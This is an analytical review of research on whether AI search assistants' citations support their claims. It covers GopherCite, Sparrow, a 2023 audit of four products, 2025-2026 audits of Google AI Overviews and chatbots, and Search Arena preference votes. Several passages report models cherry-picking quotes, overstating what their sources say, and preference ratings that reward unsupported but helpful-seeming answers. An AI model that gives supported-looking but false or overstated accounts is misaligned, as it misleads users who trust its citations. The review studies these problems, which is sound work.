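DeepMind also used the reward model to decide when GopherCite should say "I don't know". The system generates candidate answers and shows the highest-scoring one only if its score is above a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold makes GopherCite answer fewer questions but improves the quality of the answers it gives.

When the threshold was set so that GopherCite attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible. The reward score was a better guide to which answers to withhold than the probability the language model assigned to its answer.

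Declining questions meant withholding many good answers. On Natural Questions, GopherCite gave good answers to 80% of the 115 questions, or 92, when it attempted them all. When it attempted 70% of them, it gave about 80 answers, of which roughly 72 were good. It therefore declined about 35 questions, including around 20 for which it had a good answer. On ELI5, the same calculation gives about 13 good answers among 36 declined questions. Losing those answers may be acceptable in medicine or law, but not for someone who can easily check the quote.

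### Supported answers that are false

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *GopherCite*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, reported that it answered Natural Questions "correctly" about 80% of the time. The raters had judged whether the answers were plausible and supported, not whether they were correct. When AXRP's host asked how many of the answers rated plausible and supported were actually true, Irving said that the team had not made a good estimate. He thought false ones were quite infrequent.

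They were common on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out misconceptions. DeepMind had one group look at each answer with its quote and judge plausibility and support as usual. To rate the truth of the same answers, people saw each claim without its quote, next to lists of known correct and incorrect answers.

| Model | Supported and plausible | True | Informative | True and informative |
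|---|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite, supervised, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |
| Gopher with a prompt, no quotes | – | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |

Even if every true answer was also supported and plausible, true answers would account for only 22.4 of the 59.3 points, so at least 37% of all answers were supported, plausible and false. GopherCite, which quotes sources, also gave true answers less often than plain Gopher, partly because it almost always gave a definite answer, and this test counts evasive replies as true.

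The earlier example of Red Bull giving you "wings" shows how this happens. Strictly, the quoted page supports only a claim about the company's slogan. The raters also knew that the drink does not give anyone wings, so under their instructions they should have marked the answer as unsupported. Their comments suggest they saw the problem, but they still marked the answer as supported.

Menick and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the format, which requires GopherCite to back its answer with a quote. Few pages explain that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so there is nothing to quote for the true answer, but the drink's slogan supports the false one closely enough for a rater to accept it. The format works well when someone has debunked the myth. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite answered "all of it" and quoted an article rejecting the 10% myth.

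### What a single quote leaves out

GopherCite has the same incentive as WebGPT to cherry-pick evidence. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing one study when several others have failed to replicate it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested a similar situation. A language model argued for one of two answers to a question about a short story, and half the time it had to defend the wrong one. The judge could not read the story, but software verified the model's quotes from it. As the researchers selected the arguments more heavily for persuasiveness, a judge model became less accurate. When two models argued for opposite answers and each could quote the story against the other, the same selection made the judge more accurate. Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates and 78% after hearing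 one side. A model told to defend a wrong answer is a harsher case than GopherCite, but the result suggests that checking quotes for accuracy gives little protection when one side chooses all the quotes.

Menick and colleagues themselves proposed debate as the remedy. Irving described the single quote as a first step, to be followed by several quotes and an opposing model.

Evidence gathered by a separate system may also help raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave raters an AI fact-checking assistant for sentences the assistant was unsure about. Showing only its search results and selected quotes helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding its verdict and confidence made raters rely on it too much. The benefit of seeing the evidence faded as raters gained practice.

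Some claims have no suitable quote. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", GopherCite would need the occupations of every president. To support a claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", it would need to count the articles that do. Such claims can be true and easy to establish from the sources, but a system that must support each answer with one short passage will tend to avoid them or support them badly.

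### Sparrow: evidence in conversation

DeepMind extended the method to conversation in Sparrow later in 2022. Raters chose between replies with and without evidence, so the model could learn from their preferences both when to search and what to quote. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) called Sparrow a research model and proof of concept, and VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* reported that DeepMind did not consider it ready for release.

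The announcement also stated that Sparrow gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time when asked a factual question. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the 78% covers only replies in which Sparrow showed evidence. Sparrow showed evidence in 84% of the turns where raters thought it was needed, so it gave a plausible, supported answer in about 66% of those turns. This figure is slightly too low, because in about half of the cases where Sparrow showed no evidence, raters changed their minds about needing it once they saw the reply.

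Reranking again accounted for most of the improvement. The supervised version scored 57% with one reply and 76% with the reply that the reward models ranked highest of eight. Adding reinforcement learning brought it to 78%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Some of the researchers also checked whether the claims were true. They rated 82% of Sparrow's replies as true or mostly true, against 63% for a prompted model without search. The share of conversations in which users found the system trustworthy rose from 54% to 69%. Sparrow had both search and extra training, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

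In a direct comparison on GopherCite's ELI5 questions, raters preferred Sparrow's answers to GopherCite's 63% of the time, even though Sparrow's were not supported and plausible more often. The share of answers that were both was 54% for Sparrow and 59% for GopherCite, a gap that could easily be chance.

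## The 2023 audit of four search assistants

GopherCite and Sparrow were not released to the public, but by early 2023 people could use several other search assistants. Between late February and late March of that year, Liu and colleagues at Stanford collected answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They paid people to rate how helpful each answer was and then check whether its citations supported it, so the audit can show whether answers rated more helpful were also better supported by their citations.

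The audit's figures describe early products, not current ones. In spring 2026, for instance, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims in Google's AI-written search summaries, while *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) estimated that 56.7% of the checkable cited statements in medical summaries were supported.

### Queries, raters and steps

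Each product received the same 1,450 queries from 12 sets. Five sets had 150 queries each: essay questions from the entrance exam of Oxford's All Souls College, debate questions written by a GPT-3 model, old ELI5 forum posts, new ELI5 forum posts, and how-to searches based on WikiHow articles. The other seven had 100 each and came from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches that DeepMind also used for GopherCite. Liu and colleagues sorted these queries by the kind of answer Wikipedia offers, such as a paragraph, a list or a table.

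Two of the sets made it harder for a product to copy a ready-made answer. The researchers sent new ELI5 questions to the four products as soon as someone posted them, before search engines could index the discussion. They also shortened WikiHow titles to keywords, so that "How to Cut An Avocado" became "cut avocado", because the full titles led the products to copy WikiHow.

Bing Chat, Perplexity and YouChat answered almost every query. NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of them, which makes its scores harder to compare with the others'. It could leave queries unanswered because its answers appeared alongside ordinary search results.

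The 34 raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They first had to read the guidelines and pass a test on five sample answers. For each answer in the audit, a rater then went through three steps:

1. Read the query and the answer, with the citations removed, and rate how far they agreed that the answer was fluent and that it was helpful and informative.
2. Look at the answer with its citations and untick any sentence that needed no source.
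3. Compare each remaining sentence with its cited pages, mark each page as giving full, partial or no support, and judge whether several pages together supported the whole sentence.

Raters spent about four minutes on an answer with citations. That is little time to read several web pages, although they only had to find the relevant sentences.

One rater judged each answer, except in a random sample of 250 answers that three raters judged. In that sample, pairs of raters agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence. The 11,037 citation judgements that Liu and colleagues released are 73% full support, 17% partial and 10% none, so two people guessing at those rates would agree about 57% of the time. Agreement was well above chance, but a different rater would have judged a fair number of the citations differently.

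The 86% agreement on helpfulness is weaker evidence of careful rating than it seems. Liu and colleagues merged the five-point scale into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" before calculating agreement. Most ratings were also near the top of the scale, so even careless raters would often have matched.

### How well the citations did

| Assistant | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency (of 5) | Perceived utility (of 5) |
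|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.59 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.48 | 4.50 |

YouChat pulled the average recall down to 51.5%, a figure that describes none of the four products well. It left almost nine sentences in ten without full support, while the other three left about a third on average, with a mean recall of 65.0%. YouChat's answers often had no citations, which lowers recall but not precision. When it did cite a page, the page supported the sentence 63.6% of the time.

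Leaving out YouChat affects precision less, giving an average of 78.1%. Precision would be even higher if partial support always counted, since raters found at least some support in about 90% of the released judgements. The rest include cases where raters could not open the page, which Liu and colleagues counted as no support.

Results also varied with the type of question. The table gives averages for the four assistants, with a separate column for recall without YouChat.

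| Query set | Recall | Recall without YouChat | Precision | Perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Souls essay questions | 44.3% | 58.0% | 67.8% | 4.38 |
| Debate questions | 47.9% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 4.43 |
| ELI5, old posts | 48.5% | 63.7% | 73.2% | 4.45 |
| ELI5, new posts | 46.0% | 59.9% | 71.3% | 4.39 |
| How-to keywords | 52.5% | 65.9% | 78.7% | 4.48 |
| Google searches: paragraph, short answer exists | 65.9% | 77.3% | 81.5% | 4.62 |
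| Google searches: paragraph, no short answer | 59.7% | 72.3% | 78.7% | 4.60 |
| Google searches: list, short answer exists | 63.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% | 4.68 |
| Google searches: list, no short answer | 53.9% | 66.4% | 74.5% | 4.58 |
| Google searches: table, short answer exists | 60.8% | 70.9% | 74.2% | 4.55 |
| Google searches: table, no short answer | 47.1% | 58.9% | 71.1% | 4.49 |
| Google searches: no answer in Wikipedia | 53.4% | 65.3% | 73.5% | 4.52 |

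Recall was highest for questions that a web page was likely to answer outright, such as "what is the queen of spain's name", and lowest for essay questions such as "Should wealth be inheritable?" Liu and colleagues suggest that when a search finds no page that answers the question, the model adds sentences of its own. The pattern is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it by changing the search results.

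Questions that require combining facts were also difficult. If a user asks how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child, a search may find her total and the group's first award but no page with the number the user wants. Liu and colleagues describe answers to such queries as stilted collections of statements from different sources.

### Helpfulness and trust

The high ratings for fluency and utility contrast sharply with the citation scores, a combination Liu and colleagues interpret as a "facade of trustworthiness". But the raters scored how helpful and informative an answer was, not whether they trusted it. They gave these scores before seeing the citations, so neither impressive links nor the discovery that a link was irrelevant can have influenced them.

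In Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), a news article about the audit, Liu went further, saying that people should be most suspicious of the statements that look most convincing. The audit measured the usefulness of each answer as a whole, but not how convincing individual statements looked.

Later experiments did measure trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in each reply. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one or five relevant links, and some saw links taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants hovered over a citation to see its address in fewer than 10% of replies with citations.

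*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 Americans saw search answers taken from Google. Adding links made people trust the answers more, and broken or invented links increased trust as much as valid ones. These two studies are better evidence than the audit that unsupported citations can mislead people.

### A correlation from four products

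Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived utility, based on only four pairs of numbers, one for each product. They conclude that the answers that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations. If this were generally true, preference training would tend to make citations worse by rewarding answers that seem helpful.

The correlation *r* measures whether two quantities tend to be above or below their averages together:

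*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) ÷ √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

Here *x* is a product's precision, *y* is its utility, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over the four products, 74.45 and 4.50.

| Assistant | Precision minus average | Utility minus average | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | +15.05 | −0.16 | −2.41 |
| Perplexity | −1.75 | +0.06 | −0.11 |
| NeevaAI | −2.45 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
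| YouChat | −10.85 | +0.12 | −1.30 |

The last column adds up to −3.77. The squared differences add up to 353.3 for precision and 0.044 for utility, and the square root of their product is 3.94. Dividing −3.77 by 3.94 gives −0.96, so the published figure is correct.

Bing Chat and YouChat contribute almost all of the total. The correlation therefore reflects little more than the fact that raters found Bing Chat, which had the most precise citations, slightly less helpful than YouChat, which had the least precise. The gap was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, about the same as if 28 of every 100 raters had given YouChat one point more. Each average covers more than 1,100 answers, so the gap between these two products is probably real.

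Generalising to other search assistants is much harder. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, every value of *r* between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. The usual approximate 95% interval runs from −0.999 to +0.07, which is consistent with almost any negative relationship, or none. Small changes to the analysis can also reverse the sign of the correlation. If we leave out YouChat and use recall instead of precision, the correlation with utility is +0.96.

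A comparison of products also can't show that better-liked answers from the same product have worse citations. As a rough check, the results can be compared by query set. Across the 12 sets, precision and utility were positively correlated within every product, at 0.25 for Bing Chat, 0.37 for NeevaAI, 0.68 for YouChat and 0.77 for Perplexity. The first two correlations are weak enough to be chance. The other two probably arise because easy questions get answers that are both more useful and better cited, so they don't show that good citations make an answer more helpful. But none of the four gives any sign of the conflict that the −0.96 suggests.

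A better test would compare the answers that one product gave to similar questions. The released data include a utility rating and citation judgements for each answer, so other researchers could run this test.

### Does copying explain the pattern?

Liu and colleagues think copying explains why precision and utility moved in opposite directions. A page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. A model that writes more freely can fit its answer to the question, but it may write something the page does not support.

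The researchers measured copying by comparing each sentence with the passage that a rater had picked out as evidence for it. They used BLEU, which scores how many short runs of words two texts share, from 0 to 100. Bing Chat scored 44.1, NeevaAI 30.0, YouChat 28.6 and Perplexity 22.3. Products with higher scores tended to have higher citation precision, with a correlation of 0.80.

The audit's main example is Bing Chat's answer to the essay question on cooperation and competition, described earlier. Bing Chat copied that answer from search results about the wrong kind of evolution. The scores for all 150 essay questions show a similar contrast. Bing Chat had higher precision than YouChat (88.8% against 51.1%) but a lower utility rating (4.15 against 4.53). YouChat's recall on these questions was 3.2%, so its raters were mostly praising text without supporting citations.

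Copying plausibly explains Bing Chat's citation precision, but the evidence that it explains the other three assistants' precision is weak. Excluding Bing Chat changes the correlation between copying and precision from 0.80 to −0.41. Perplexity copied the least, yet its citations were more precise than YouChat's. The BLEU scores also cover only sentences with at least partial support, so we can't tell from them whether the unsupported sentences were further from the wording of their sources.

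Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, ran a more controlled test. They had GPT-4 answer questions by stringing together quotations, then rewrite each answer in three ways: as a paraphrase, as a more concise answer that could draw conclusions from the quotations, and as an answer with extra information. Because all versions started from the same quotations, differences in search results could not explain the outcome. Raters evaluated answers to 480 questions.

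Perceived utility rose as the answers moved away from the sources' wording, as the copying explanation predicts, but citation precision stayed between 95% and 100%. Worledge and colleagues attribute this precision to the system choosing its quotations before it wrote the answer. The share of fully supported sentences did fall, and it fell markedly in the version that GPT-4 was told to expand.

Their definition of precision is more lenient than the audit's because a citation passes if it supports any claim in its sentence. About 90% of the citations in the 2023 data would also pass by that standard, so the improvement is smaller than a comparison with 74.5% would suggest. When they tested Google's Gemini in 2024, raters found its answers about as useful as the concise rewrites, but its share of fully supported sentences was only 15.0%, more than 80% lower than theirs. Useful answers can therefore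 have good citations, even if those from some products on sale did not.

### What the audit implies for preference training

The four products resembled the research systems in form. Perplexity described its product as inspired by WebGPT, and Liu and colleagues place all four in the same line of work as WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow. The companies did not disclose whether they had also trained their models on people's preferences between cited answers.

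Microsoft published the most about its product. According to *The new Bing* (2023), the system sent the user's message and the top search results to GPT-4 and instructed it to base the answer on those results. Microsoft warned that answers could still include information that was not in the sources, particularly for calculations, financial data, exact dates and prices. *Building the New Bing* explains that Microsoft was collecting user feedback to improve the system and planned to give the model four times as much search material. It does not explain whether the feedback would be used to train the model or would include citation checks.

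The products also differed in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of training. Bing Chat used GPT-4. Willison (2024) recalls that Perplexity was at about that time built on GPT-3.5 and Microsoft's Bing search. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that YouChat ran on a model developed by its own maker. Any of these differences, or the companies' instructions to their models, could explain the gaps in recall and precision.

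The audit shows that people can rate an answer highly when its citations are poor or missing. A developer choosing among the four by perceived utility would have picked YouChat over Perplexity, by 4.62 to 4.56, even though Perplexity's recall was six times as high. A reward model trained on ratings like these would also fail to account for citation quality, because the raters scored the answers without seeing the citations. WebGPT's raters read the quotes before choosing an answer, and GopherCite's were told to put support first, so the audit is not evidence against that kind of training.

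If anything, the results for ELI5 questions point the other way. Recall on the old posts averaged 63.7% for the three better products in the audit, well below the 95% support that Chen and colleagues found for WebGPT. The gap is partly due to measurement, since only the audit required each sentence to be supported by the pages cited for it. WebGPT also benefited from best-of-64, which would be expensive for a free search product. Even so, adopting WebGPT's format did not guarantee citations as good as WebGPT's.

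## Audits of search assistants in 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues paid people to check citations by hand in 2023, but language models did most of the checking in the audits of 2025 and 2026, which let researchers cover far more claims. These audits' estimates of how often citations fail range from under 4% to over 97%. Much of that spread comes from different ways of counting failures, as three audits of one Google product show.

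### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. For 7,583 of them, Google showed an AI Overview, its AI-written summary above the search results. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into single claims, about 13 in each, and compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited. Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support in those pages.

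Most of these failures were omissions. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the fact. One such claim was that Coachella tickets were on sale at AXS. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although according to its source the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the other 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

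Some of the 11.0% is an artefact, because the software did not read social media pages and weather pages had often changed by the time it fetched them. If every omitted or contradicted claim in an overview that cited social media were in fact supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

The cited sites were on average more credible than the rest of the first page of results, but not than the top three. Source quality was only weakly related to whether the citations supported the claims, so raters who reward credible sources would not necessarily be rewarding answers whose citations support their claims.

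Researchers at Northwestern University sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 for *Does the Citation Matter?*. They estimated that 43% of the cited statements they could check lacked support. In the spring study, 5% of claims in health overviews had failed, but that figure comes from just 74 overviews.

The third audit falls between the first two. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an analysis that the AI company Oumi did for the *New York Times*. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, and found that 33% of 4,876 claims were unsupported. Oumi sells tools for building claim checkers like the one it used, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

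| | *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Webb | *Does the Citation Matter?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Short factual questions | Health questions, many of them long |
| Unit | Single fact, about 13 per overview | Claim, about 3 per overview | Paragraph or bullet point |
| What could support it | Any page cited in the overview | Any passage cited in the overview | Only the pages cited beside it |
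| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi++ | HallOumi, corrected for its errors |
| Unsupported | 11% | 33% | 43% |

### Failed claims and failed answers

An audit's failure rate depends on whether it counts claims or whole answers. If an answer makes ten claims and its sources support nine of them, the failure rate is 10% by claim, but 100% by answer if an answer passes only when every claim has support.

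The gap between the two rates depends on how the failures are spread. If ten such answers contain one failure each, the rates are still 10% and 100%, but if all ten failures are in the same answer, both are 10%.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 11.0% of claims failed, but 58.1% of overviews contained at least one failed claim. If claims had failed independently, an overview with 13 claims would have had about a 22% chance (0.89^13) of containing no failed claims. But 41.9% of overviews had none, so the failures were concentrated in some of the overviews.

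Counting whole answers instead of individual claims also removes most of the disagreement with Oumi. Webb reports that 52% of overviews answered the question correctly but made at least one unsupported claim. Including incorrect overviews with unsupported claims could raise this to 61% at most. The two studies' results differ threefold when claims are counted, partly because the university researchers divided each overview into many more claims.

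### Which page has to support the claim

A reader who clicks on a citation expects the cited page to support the sentence beside it. An auditor can require the same or accept support from any page in the answer's list of sources.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared several such rules on the same answers. They collected 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 prompts to models through the companies' APIs. They then used judge models to check each claim against the citation directly after it, the answer's other citations, and pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite.

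The citation directly after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages that the assistant had found but not cited. Roughly 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page, cited or uncited. The failure rate for the same answers is therefore 54% to 70% if only the citation directly after a claim counts, and roughly 15% to 20% if any page the assistant found counts.

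Fabricated citations were rare, at 1% to 2%. Usually the problem was that the assistant cited a real page that did not support the claim, or failed to cite a page that did. When an uncited page supports a claim, this suggests that the assistant used the page without crediting it, but the fact could also have come from the model's training.

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used two of these rules. In August 2025, they put 303 questions to nine versions of public products and had GPT-5 compare the statements in each answer with all the sources the answer listed. A statement counted as unsupported if no listed source supported it. Citation accuracy, which is close to citation precision, was the share of citations whose own page supported the statement.

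In ordinary search mode, You.com and Perplexity left 23% to 47% of relevant statements unsupported. Citation accuracy for these two and Bing ranged from 40% to 68%. The table covers GPT-5's search mode and five "deep research" or similar modes, which take longer and write reports from many searches.

| System | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
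| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

YouChat had the second-best citation accuracy, even though three quarters of its relevant statements had no support from any source. A system's citations can be accurate while most of its text is unsupported.

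The Perplexity figures are hard to reconcile, however. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, of which three or four were accurate, yet 97.5% of their relevant statements reportedly had no support. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that GPT-5 had classed as irrelevant to the question, as it did with more than three quarters of Perplexity's statements. The extreme rates may therefore reflect this sorting step as much as the products. The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% in its results table and 40.3% in its text.

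### How strict the judge is

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) show how much an audit's results depend on which model judges the citations. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about 2,100 medical, economic and general questions and told it to support its claims with YouTube videos, which produced 11,943 claim-video pairs. Three models then compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

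As judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast labeled 3.7% to 6.5% of claims unsupported, depending on the subject, while GPT-5.2 labeled 12.2% to 18.7% unsupported. All three checked the same claims against the same videos, so the difference comes entirely from the judges. GPT-5.2 mostly flagged claims as exaggerating what was said in the video, whereas the other two mainly flagged details as missing from the video.

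The human labels did not show how strict a judge should be. GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 94% of claims. It agreed with a second annotator, who labelled a different sample, on 82%. The second annotator accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had rejected.

Transcripts also leave out what appears on screen. When the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to check a sample of claims against the videos, the supported share rose from 50% to 62.6%, so about a quarter of the claims marked unsupported may have had support.

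All three judges rejected claims more often when the claims' wording differed more from the video's. This fits Liu and colleagues' 2023 explanation for Bing Chat's precise citations, that a source is more likely to support text copied from it, but the evidence in both cases is only correlational.

Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the two lenient judges, also produced the 11.0% figure for AI Overviews, so a stricter judge might have found more failures. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked, but Grok had marked only 40 of the claims in that sample as supported. With only 40, the annotators could easily have missed an error rate of a few percent among the claims Grok passed, which would matter because it passed 89% of all claims.

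HallOumi, the classifier in the medical audit, was too strict. Against human labels for 100 statements, it passed 76.1% of those that people considered supported and rejected 90.9% of the others. It therefore wrongly passed 9.1% of unsupported statements. If the true share of supported statements is *s*, the share it passes should be

0.761*s* + 0.091(1 − *s*).

HallOumi passed 47.1%. Solving for *s* gives (0.471 − 0.091) ÷ (0.761 − 0.091), or 56.7%. The 95% interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, mainly because the correction depends on only 100 labels.

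Another choice in *Does the Citation Matter?* may have had the opposite effect, making the measured support rate too high. When one of a statement's cited pages was unreadable, the researchers counted the statement if another page supported it but excluded it if none did. This removed 2,618 possible failures and no successes.

### Easy and contested questions

The Northwestern researchers suggest that their harder questions may explain why they found so many more failures than the spring study. Their results support this only modestly. HallOumi passed 52.2% of statements for the simplest questions and 46.3% for the most complex. Limiting the sample to short, single questions raised the overall pass rate from 47.1% to only 49.9%. Oumi's questions were short and factual, and a third of the claims still failed. The rule about which page counts and the choice of judge probably explain more of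 the gap.

Support rates do not measure whether an answer to a contested question gives only one side. Venkit and colleagues included 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. GPT-5's deep research mode had by far the best-supported statements, yet it gave only one side in 55% of its answers to these questions, and Copilot did so in 95%. The WebGPT researchers warned of this risk in 2021.

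### Whether support has improved since 2023

In the 2023 audit, citations fully supported an average of 51.5% of sentences. This figure is not directly comparable with the 89% support rate for AI Overviews. The 2023 raters required the pages cited beside a sentence to support all of it, while the 2026 study checked smaller units and accepted support from any page cited in the overview.

Audits with rules closer to those of 2023 report lower figures of 57% for medical overviews and 30% to 46% for the chatbots that Amani and colleagues studied. Venkit and colleagues tested later versions of three of the original products, Bing, Perplexity and You.com. Their citation accuracy was between 40% and 68%, whereas their citation precision in 2023 was between 64% and 90%. This is weak evidence of a decline, because more than half of the newer questions were debate questions and the judge's verdicts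 correlated with human ones at only 0.62. These studies do not establish a change in either direction. Testing for one would require sending the 2023 queries to today's products and scoring the answers by the 2023 rules.

Oumi came closest to repeating a measurement. It compared Google's overviews for the same 158 questions in late 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and in early 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

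| Overview | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The 19-point rise in correct answers with an unsupported claim is too large to attribute to chance. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Google replied that the study had "serious holes" and objected, among other things, that people do not normally search for questions like those in SimpleQA. This is a good reason to doubt that the percentages apply to ordinary searches, but a weaker reason to doubt the rise, since the questions were the same both times. A more serious problem is that the comparison counts whole answers, so if overviews became longer, more of them would contain an unsupported claim even if each claim was as well supported as before.

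Still, the results suggest that an answer's accuracy is not a reliable sign that its citations support its claims. In the medical audit, too, the share of an overview's statements that its citations supported had almost no correlation (0.01) with its score on criteria written by physicians, and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them.

More recent models still overstate what their sources contain. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested how AI systems describe earlier work on a research question. Of the cited papers that belonged in one lower category of relevance, three systems (Astra, Luna and Sonnet) described 18% to 24% as near matches to the question. In a separate test, where the researchers supplied the papers, the systems claimed 38 near matches, and independent checks rejected 26 of them. When the systems checked these claims themselves,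 they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a model can write an overstatement that it would reject if asked to check. Better training might therefore reduce such errors even if the model is no more capable.

### Why audits cannot isolate preference training

As in 2023, differences between products could come from their models, search engines or instructions as well as from preference training. Comparing versions of one product is not much better, because a company can change several of these at once. For example, when Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, the model's whole training changed, and Google may also have changed its search system or instructions.

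Changing an assistant's instructions without retraining it can affect how often it searches the web. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions from GPT-5.3-chat, the number of prompts for which it searched fell from 634 to 478 out of 1,000. They did not measure whether citations supported claims in this test, but an assistant that does not search has no new pages to cite.

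An audit that tests a model through a developer API, such as the one of Gemini's video citations, may not describe what ordinary users see. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared answers to the same mental health questions from consumer products and from models accessed through an API. In English, ChatGPT cited 641 different websites, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, accessed through the API, cited 21. Google's and Perplexity's models were much closer to their products.

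Companies also disclose little about how they train their models to cite. Suppose an audit finds that 11% of a finished product's claims lack support. The rate could have been 20% or 5% before preference training, so the audit can't show whether that training helped. To measure its effect, researchers need to compare the same model before and after preference training, using the same source pages and the same judge.

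## Search Arena: what users of search assistants vote for

Companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to measure its effect on citations, but researchers can study the preferences that such training would use. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) released more than 12,000 votes in which people compared two answers from search assistants. They also checked whether the citations in a sample of the answers supported the claims. Citations that did not support their claims were correlated with winning votes almost as strongly as citations that did.

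### Anonymous pairs

Search Arena is a public website where a user asks two search assistants a question and sees the answers side by side. The site hides which models wrote them. At any point in the conversation, the user can vote for one answer, call a tie or mark both as bad.

Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations with 13 models, mostly search models from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI. Users voted in 12,652 of them, about half. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries, and 58% of their prompts were in English. Only 19% of the prompts asked for a simple fact. The rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or practical help.

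Users could check the answers through clickable citations, but they voted by their own standards, without detailed instructions like those given to WebGPT's raters. Search Arena's votes are therefore probably closer to the feedback a company would get from its own customers. They also have an advantage over hired raters' judgements, because voters know what they wanted when they asked the question.

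### How citations enter the vote model

The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, with an extra term for the feature they wanted to study:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*s*_A − *s*_B + *γz*)

Here *s*_A and *s*_B are the overall strengths of the two models that wrote the answers, *z* is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and *γ* is the weight that best fits the votes. If *γ* is positive, answers with more of the feature tend to win more often than their models' strengths would predict. Because the fit accounts for each model's strength, a positive weight for citations does not simply mean that the best models cite a lot.

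The method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis of votes on ordinary chatbots. It measures the lead as a proportion:

*z* = normalised (*x*_A − *x*_B) ÷ (*x*_A + *x*_B)

If *x* is the number of citations, the ratio is 0.2 both for six against four and for twelve against eight. LMSYS chose this form because a difference of 20 words or word pieces matters much more between two short answers than between two long ones.

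Neither paper defines "normalised". It usually means dividing by the standard deviation, which would make one unit a fairly typical gap. Without such a step, one unit would be the largest possible gap, where one answer has citations and the other has none. Either way, the coefficients below describe a one-unit lead, not one extra citation.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead, from an even start |
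|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
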